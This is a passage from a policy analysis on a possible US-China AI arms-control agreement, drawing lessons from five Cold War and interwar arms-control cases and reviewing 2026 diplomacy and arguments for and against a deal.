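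Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond before an outsider could finish one. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

For the leading country, open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a breakout, because both sides can restart on the same day. The four months are useful only if the leader can restart its programme in that time, so it would have to keep its researchers and data centres ready throughout the pause. Notice would not slow the race that followed. If a country left Plan A in 2033, both sides would restart with about a hundred times the compute they had in 2030.

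## What happened when earlier leaders gave up an advantage or kept it

The United States limited its battleships in 1922, offered to give up its atomic bombs in 1946, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, abandoned biological weapons in 1969, and kept its lead in missile warheads in 1972. In most of these cases it was ahead of its main rival or could easily have got further ahead. Historians know roughly how large each lead was, who had to move first, how the two sides checked each other, who cheated, and where the United States stood ten years later.

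### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and nobody knew how long that would last. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant had predicted in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The CIA's view was closer to Groves's. Its 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest.

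The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, writes that spying on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Three weeks after the test, CIA analysts were still predicting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

The American offer began with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a government report of March 1946 written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. Plan A's principle of reversibility has a similar purpose.

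Under the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), secrecy would also end, though the United States could release its knowledge in stages. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the report's promise that once the plan was in full operation, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. In his 1946 speech (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive), he said that once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how.

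Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then agree on ways to enforce the ban. Each order put a different country at risk:

- Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources early on, while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn a great deal and then walk away having given up very little.
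- Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before it could find out whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had in fact launched a crash programme in August 1945.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the Soviet case. He pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

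Baruch also worried about what is now called breakout. He told the United Nations that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized a plant that the new authority had built on its territory. Secret preparation could shorten this further. Sharing the technology would therefore have reduced the warning time, as happens in Gan's model when a follower gains research capacity.

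The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of talks on Baruch's proposals in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changed its position. The United States was bringing its troops home from Europe and wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. On 31 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no effect.

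Soviet cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin made one apparent concession. In November, after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he was probably trying to make the Soviet alternative look reasonable, since he was still rushing to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

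Oppenheimer blamed both governments. He thought Baruch had presented a negotiating position instead of a basis for agreement, and that Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, and think success would have required very different conditions, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries being equally strong. If they are right, the plan's failure is weak evidence of how a staged offer would work with a rival that wanted a deal.

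With no agreement in place, neither country could cheat on one, and the United States kept its lead in numbers. In 1955 it had about 2,400 nuclear weapons against some 200 Soviet ones. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) found that the United States led in numbers by 6 to 10 years during the build-up. But it was less safe than before. It no longer had a monopoly, and a few Soviet bombs could destroy American cities. Burr adds that the 1949 Soviet test led to calls in Washington for massive military spending and made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

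### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large new battleships. The American lead over Japan was mostly in its capacity to build more ships. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55% as many battleships and battlecruisers as the United States but only 18% of its GDP. In a long race, the United States could have built a much larger fleet than Japan.

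It accepted fixed limits instead. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, lists the total tonnage of capital ships (large warships) that each country could keep.

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

With few exceptions, nobody could build new capital ships for ten years. After that, countries could replace ships at least 20 years old with ships of up to 35,000 tons. The United States also promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder for the US to fight Japan in the western Pacific.

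The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some old and some still under construction. He made the offer conditional on British and Japanese cuts, so the United States did not have to disarm first. Japan wanted to keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and the final compromise allowed it to. In return, Japan scrapped more of its older ships, the United States finished two similar battleships that were over 90% complete, and Britain built two new ones.

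Japanese officials disagreed about whether the limits helped Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō thought a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less, even if Japan had to limit its own. The president of Japan's Naval Staff College also recognised that the United States could keep outbuilding Japan, but he concluded that Japan should prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war he considered inevitable.

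The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, so its five members relied on spies to check compliance. They broadly kept to the limits on capital ships. But they built many cruisers, whose total numbers the treaty did not restrict, and Japan made some of its cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. AI developers might similarly shift their effort to whatever an agreement did not limit.

Ten years later, the treaty was still in force, and the parties had extended the building holiday through 1936 in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps). The United States still had the larger fleet, but Japan had seized Manchuria. At the end of 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It then secretly built two battleships of about 64,000 tons each, nearly twice the old limit.

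The United States had given up ships but kept an economy that could build more. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%. Most of the new ships were not ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but they gave the United States overwhelming superiority later in the war. Britain had more trouble rearming, partly because its shipyards and armour makers had shrunk during the years without orders. A country that pauses AI development could likewise lose some of its ability to restart, even if it keeps its chips.

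### The test ban talks of 1963

By the early 1960s, the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, had carried out more tests, and had much more experience with underground testing. A complete test ban would have slowed both countries' work on new warheads while leaving the United States ahead.

Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year at sites where instruments had detected suspicious tremors, and Washington asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and a cheater might also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This could work, but it required difficult construction and suitable rock. Opponents of a ban assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

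Neither number came from a calculation of how many visits would be enough. An example with invented figures shows how much the difference might have mattered. If 50 tremors a year look suspicious, five of them are secret tests, and an inspector who visits the site of a test always finds proof, then three visits to randomly chosen sites have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. Even with seven visits, a cheater would often escape. Better seismometers could help more than extra visits if they narrowed the list of suspicious tremors.

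The gap between three and seven visits was also a matter of pride. Washington had earlier asked for about 20. Khrushchev told an American visitor that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans would agree, and that he had looked foolish when they asked for more.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. The United States already had aircraft that collected radioactive dust from the air. They had detected the first Soviet test in 1949. That was the detection system's 112th alert, and Burr notes that the previous 111 had natural causes.

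President Kennedy had announced in June that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. This was a low-risk first move because the United States could detect Soviet tests and respond. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that limiting the Soviets to underground tests would slow their progress and prolong America's technological lead. The treaty was therefore more like a mutual freeze than an arrangement to let the Soviet Union catch up.

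The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a well-prepared series that included the largest bomb ever tested. The United States tested underground within two weeks but took almost eight months to return to atmospheric tests. American officials saw from this how hard it could be to restart. To win support for the 1963 test ban treaty, Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and ready to resume testing.

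Radioactive gas from some underground tests drifted across borders, and the two sides argued over whether this broke the treaty. But neither appears to have secretly tested in the atmosphere. Almost 500 of the Soviet Union's 715 tests were underground, most of them after the treaty.

The treaty did not limit the number of bombs. In 1965 the United States had about five times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but by 1975 it had only about 1.4 times as many. The Soviet build-up explains this change better than the test ban does. A treaty banning all nuclear tests came only in 1996, after an international group of scientists had spent two decades working on ways to verify it. It has still not come into force.

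### Multiple warheads and the SALT I agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s, the United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Soviet Union reached each step about five years later.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile could make attacking first more attractive. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, the attacker can destroy only 500 silos by firing everything it has. If each missile has ten, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Both countries would then fear losing their missiles if they waited.

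American officials wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to compensate for the growing number of Soviet missiles. The two countries discussed a ban in 1970, but, as in 1946, each government proposed terms that protected its own position and probably expected the other to refuse. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a weapon that the United States had already tested. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, so that it could catch up.

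Delay also made a ban harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. The best evidence came from flight tests, when other countries could watch the warheads separate. Once a country had finished testing, its rival could not rule out that the country had secretly put multiple warheads on its missiles.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. One limited missile defences and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but neither limited how many separately targeted warheads (MIRVs) a missile could carry. The Soviet Union was allowed about 1,600 land-based launchers and 950 on submarines, while the United States was allowed 1,054 and 710. The Nixon administration accepted the lower totals partly because American missiles carried more warheads.

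That advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and soon deployed them on missiles that were often larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. By 1982, it had more than twice as many warheads on land-based missiles as the United States, although the United States had more on submarines. American strategists feared that a surprise attack could destroy most of their silos. One proposed answer was to shuttle 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

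In late 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, told reporters he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. In 1993, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to remove them from land-based missiles. The treaty never came into force, but the United States finished removing MIRVs from its own land-based missiles in 2014.

Norris thinks this was typical of the arms race. The Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, so the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority. Despite Kissinger's regret, a ban on MIRVs may not have been possible. The Soviet Union would have had to stop before testing them, which would have left it permanently less knowledgeable about them than the United States, and Soviet leaders had shown no sign that they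 would accept this.

The United States and the Soviet Union later accused each other of breaking the SALT I agreements. Both mostly kept to the limits on launchers, but the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that a large radar station in Siberia violated the agreement on missile defences.

The United States accepted lower limits on launchers than the Soviet Union because it led in warheads, but that lead lasted only a few years. It could make the same mistake with AI if it accepted a cap on its chips because its training methods were better. China might learn those methods within a year or two, and the United States would still be bound by the cap.

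### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The country had a large programme and had tested ways to spread germs over wide areas. Nobody in Washington knew how the programme compared with the Soviet one, so the size of any American lead is uncertain.

Nixon asked for nothing in return for giving up biological weapons. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections.

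The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments a much clearer picture of the programme, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

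The violation did the United States little harm. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it, and the known deaths from the Sverdlovsk leak were Soviet. The United States later paid to dismantle some former Soviet facilities and to find peaceful work for their scientists. It had also saved money by not running a programme that its own officials did not want.

But the danger was much greater than the harm that occurred. Soviet scientists prepared smallpox as a weapon, while the United States had stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972. For almost 20 years, American officials did not know the full extent of the threat. If the Soviet Union had attacked, many people might have died before doctors recognised the disease. The United States was relying on nuclear deterrence, which works only if the victim can identify the attacker.

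Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was being honest. Many Soviet officials assumed that the American programme continued in secret. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he changed his mind only when he visited the American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a secret programme.

Later attempts to add verification failed. Daley blames the difficulty of telling a weapons plant from a brewery, along with disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defences against biological attack. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect its companies and its defensive research.

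### The five cases compared

| Case | Size of the lead | What the United States did | Who moved first | How the sides checked | Who cheated | The United States ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Treaty, 1922** | Much greater building capacity than Japan | Accepted a fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | All scrapped ships together | Open observation and spies | Japan exceeded some cruiser limits, then left openly | Larger fleet than Japan and still able to outbuild it |
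| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | About four years | Offered its monopoly in stages | Neither; each wanted the other to take the greater early risk | Planned international ownership and inspection | No agreement to break | Far more weapons, but no monopoly |
| **Test ban, 1963** | More weapons and more testing experience | Gave up atmospheric tests, kept underground ones | The United States, after a pause it could easily reverse | Air samples, satellites and seismometers | Neither, apart from leaks from underground tests | Still ahead, but by much less |
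| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Unknown | Gave up the weapons without conditions | The United States | No inspections | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | No biological weapons, facing a large secret arsenal |
| **MIRVs, 1972** | About five years | Kept its lead in warheads | Neither; both went on to deploy them | Satellites counted launchers, not warheads | Disputes over both agreements; one clear Soviet violation on missile defence | Behind in warheads on land-based missiles |

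These cases cannot establish a general rule. They are famous and well documented, so they may differ from arms control in general. Four of the five involve the same two rivals, and many officials worked on more than one of them. Even if five cases chosen at random had all turned out well, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, because that rate would still produce five successes in a row about 5% of the time. These five were not chosen at random, and not all of them turned out well. Zaidi and Dafoe give a similar warning about the Baruch Plan alone. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, rather than relying on the outcome, because a single large shock might have changed it.

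### Lessons that carry over to AI

Each side has to worry that the other will stop halfway. In 1946, each superpower wanted the steps ordered so that it would be safer if the deal collapsed. Starting an AI agreement with a full survey of chips would resemble Baruch's survey of uranium, because China would reveal more than the United States, and Washington could then withdraw. The naval treaty avoided this problem by having all the countries scrap ships at the same time. The United States and China could do the same by opening matching groups of data centres simultaneously.

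A leader can limit what it builds without giving up its ability to build more. The United States did this in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It was slow to resume nuclear testing after an informal pause ended in 1961, and when it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, it insisted on staying ready to test. Staying ready to restart AI development would reassure officials who fear that China might break the agreement.

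The history of MIRVs is the best argument for an early limit. A government can give up a weapon more easily before its armed forces depend on it, and a rival can verify that promise more easily before anyone has finished testing. An AI agreement might therefore ban a risky method, such as letting models keep learning while in use, before any company has made it work well. But developers may not recognise that early which methods are dangerous.

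The history of uranium shows the risk of relying on a single bottleneck for arms control. In 1946, experts thought good ore was rare enough for an international authority to control. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found too much for this to work. Advanced chips are much harder to produce than ore is to find, so the AI bottleneck may last longer, but a treaty that relied on it for decades would carry a similar risk.

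### Differences that matter for AI

**Civilian use.** Battleships had no civilian use, and civilian nuclear power did not yet exist in 1946. Companies already use AI throughout the economy, so limits and inspections would both cost more. Of the five cases, biological research is the most like AI in this respect, and it also had the worst cheating. Helping other countries with civilian technology can also spread military knowledge. In 1953, President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear know-how in return for a promise not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology and later built nuclear weapons.

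The United States had a lead of about four years in atomic bombs and five in multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), but its lead in AI is six to eight months. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, so a similar negotiation over AI could take about four times as long as the lead. The models that worried officials at the start would be obsolete by the time they signed. An AI agreement would probably need temporary limits during the talks and a quick way to revise them afterwards.

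Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. In all five cases, the country that fell behind had time to recover, so Norris can describe superiority as something nobody managed to keep. An intelligence explosion might not leave time to recover. The biological weapons case is therefore poor evidence that a leader could survive large-scale cheating on an AI treaty.

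**No settled parity.** Negotiators could count warship tonnage in 1922 and missile launchers in 1972, though the 1972 count left out warheads. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements also depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. The United States and China have not accepted anything similar in AI. They could agree on a ratio of chips, but the same chips become more useful as algorithms improve, and a 5 to 3 ratio in compute would not mean a 5 to 3 ratio in power.

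The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is more hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he compares the AI race with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for rapid détente through AI arms control. Baruch spoke less than a year after Hiroshima, and the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. But AI has not yet caused a disaster that everyone can see, so leaders would have to act on a danger that many of them still doubt.

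## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a deal

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to slow down, cap its compute or admit inspectors.

### The diplomatic record to early December 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first round in September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Xi's visit, the two presidents set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios,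 who directs science and technology policy at the White House, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and uses the term for the whole technology, including ordinary chatbots, not only for AI that far exceeds the best humans. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its statement alongside the account of the same agreement from China's State Council, which used "AI" instead.

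US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

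Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese account says only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

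On that trip, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China and on renting them to Chinese companies abroad.

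The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German report from 2 December, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the topics.

### Why a tie suits the follower better

An agreement that leaves both countries equal gives more to the country that is behind. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much more. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points in total, and a catastrophe leaves both countries with nothing. If a race ends well, both expect the United States to get 75 points and China 25. An agreement would lower the chance of catastrophe to 10%. If a race has a chance *q* of ending in catastrophe, the United States should accept a share of *x* points only if

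0.9*x* ≥ 75(1 − *q*).

China should accept its share, 100 − *x*, only if 0.9(100 − *x*) ≥ 25(1 − *q*). The table shows the range of American shares that both countries would accept.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Smallest share the United States would accept | Largest American share China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 67% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 33% | 89% |

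The United States would accept an equal split only if it thought a race carried at least a 40% chance of catastrophe. At exactly 40%, it would expect 45 points with or without the agreement, while the agreement would raise China's expected score from 15 to 45. An American official who put the risk at 20% would reject an equal split but could accept a deal that gave the United States about two-thirds of the benefits.

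Senior American officials talk as if losing the AI race were much riskier than running it. Bessent calls China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for America (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also thinks China came to talk only because the US is ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

### Relative gains

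The calculation assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry about how much their partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy. He expressed a state's satisfaction as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds the difference.

In the example above, with an equal split and a 50% chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement would raise the American score by 7.5 points and the Chinese score by 32.5. If these gains are the payoffs in Grieco's formula, American satisfaction is 7.5 − 25k, which is negative if k is above 0.3. An American government that minded China's larger gain even moderately would therefore refuse an agreement that made its own country better off.

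Two 1991 replies to Grieco help show when the fear that a partner will gain more should stop a state from making a deal. Duncan Snidal found that this fear weakens as the number of countries grows, since a state that gains less than one partner may still gain more than the others. This is little help in AI, where only two countries are near the front. Robert Powell argued that unequal gains matter only if the partner could benefit from using them in a war, so states can tolerate them when fighting would do the partner more harm than good.

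Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so on Powell's account both countries should be able to tolerate a tie in AI unless AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The worry that the other side would gain more from a deal is therefore strongest among people who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. Many of them also expect very powerful AI to be hard to control, which gives them a reason to want the agreement.

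### The case against any deal

In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published the most sweeping rejection of AI arms control, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours arms control because it is behind. They say American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China would learn about the restricted technology by cheating, while the United States would stop learning about it.

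According to the article, verification is almost impossible. A company could use one model for legal work, fraudulent emails and protein design on the same day without changing anything an inspector could count. The article discloses that Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument. The argument is a good objection to a rule about how people use AI, but a much weaker one to a limit on large training runs.

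Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They want the controls to cover even chips that have already left the factory. To enforce this, American officials would have to find out where chips are and who is using them, without China's cooperation. If they could do that, inspectors with permission to enter Chinese data centres should be able to do it more easily. Otherwise, the export controls would leak too. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe such leaks, including a Singapore fraud case over the destination of servers with restricted chips.

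Critics who expect China to cheat base this mainly on trade agreements and on the conduct of the Soviet Union and interwar Germany. In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, Sean Durns also cites Soviet violations, but he adds that the United States might not notice a Chinese violation, because China began breaking up American spy networks in the country about fifteen years ago. This is a serious problem for an agreement that relies on spies. It also makes inspections more valuable to Washington, which has fewer other ways to learn about secret Chinese projects.

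Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations worked on AI policy towards China under President Biden and, before that, on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he supports talks on shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons but does not expect them to produce useful limits yet. He recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He would keep those controls off the agenda and tighten them as far as possible, which he calls "maximum pressure".

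These critics disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg think it strongly prefers AI arms control, but McGuire thinks it is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits. Both could be right if Beijing likes general rules that would restrain American companies but dislikes inspections and caps at home. Washington could find out by proposing a specific limit with inspections on both sides, and it would lose little if China refused.

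McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons would remain the only military area in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, covers every major military operation and would prove McGuire wrong if it were put into practice. So far, it has no written text, no definitions and no way to check compliance.

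### Whether China treats arms control as a struggle

McGuire is pessimistic partly because of Chinese military writing. He says leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and blame the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it.

Chinese official statements about AI sound more open to cooperation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks. Chinese academics have been hopeful too. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) published an analysis that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The university's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026)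 discusses how the two countries could move from reopening talks to managing strategic risks.

These texts are good evidence that Beijing wants to talk. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would accept limits, since Beijing doesn't offer to restrain Chinese AI in any of them. It could have published them all, especially for foreign readers, even if it saw the talks as a struggle.

China's conduct in other fields offers some evidence of whether it would accept a deal on AI. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants. In 1996, it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never ratified it. American officials have questioned China's compliance with several agreements. China has also refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, arguing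 that those two countries have far more weapons and should cut first. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

China has accepted some intrusive rules that apply to many countries, but it has resisted bilateral limits while it was behind. It also has a reason to dislike transparency. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms control scholar, has argued that keeping the size of a small nuclear force vague helps to protect it. A survey of China's chips could show Washington exactly how short of compute China is. If Beijing thinks about AI as it has about nuclear weapons, it would object most to a freeze that began with a survey, and less to an agreement that let it catch up.

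Governments that hold the "struggle" view, treating arms control as a form of competition, still sign treaties when they expect to do better with them than without them. In 1963, McNamara recommended the test ban to the Senate partly because it would prolong America's technological lead.

### The case for a deal, and whether Beijing thinks it is losing

Supporters of a deal think that both countries underestimate how much they could lose by racing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that winning might bring unassailable military dominance, but coming second could mean annihilation. They also fear that the race could lead to preventive attacks and cuts to safety work. In their view, all a country would lose by making peace is "a shot at ruling the world".

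Under a deal, the United States could also lose customers, exclusive methods and some of its protection against Chinese hacking. The case for a deal is stronger if the American lead will probably shrink anyway, because the United States would be trading a temporary advantage for promises that might last longer, provided it could check that China was keeping them.

China's interest in a deal depends on how it expects the race to go. Bessent thinks Beijing is talking because it is behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say instead that Washington called for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media would probably say this whatever the leadership believed, so it is weak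 evidence of Beijing's private view.

China's chip purchases suggest that it is not desperate to close the gap quickly. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with an American licence, Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is trying to build its own supply and is many years behind, but a government desperate to catch up would have good reason to buy every chip it could. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that Beijing is trying to gain time and to forestall new export controls. Beijing probably wants time because it expects its position to improve.

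If both sides are optimistic about how they would fare in a race, a deal can be impossible. In the earlier example, suppose the United States still expects 75 points from a race that ends well, but China expects 50 instead of 25. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the United States wants at least 67% of the benefits, and China will let it have at most 56%. No split satisfies both unless they put the chance of catastrophe at 28% or more. Exchanging test results could bring their expectations closer, though in some models rivals race harder when they learn they are nearly level.

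### Bargaining now, later or after a crisis

People who want an agreement eventually disagree about when the United States should seek one.

The argument for bargaining now is that the lead gives the United States something to trade, and that AI gets more dangerous every month. There would also be less time to respond to cheating as stocks of compute grow. The fear that the lead will soon disappear is a weaker reason to hurry, because China has trailed by roughly the same amount for about three years.

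The tools for verifying an AI agreement are not ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification, according to Noahpinion. An agreement signed in early 2027 could include accident warnings, declarations of chips and perhaps a temporary cap on very large training runs. It could not yet rely on checks that show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else. Bargaining now therefore makes sense only if the first agreement is modest and the two countries can add to it later.

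McGuire would widen the American lead before seeking a deal. He thinks much tighter chip controls could extend it from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China would then see American AI as a profound threat and might accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He thinks China would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating.

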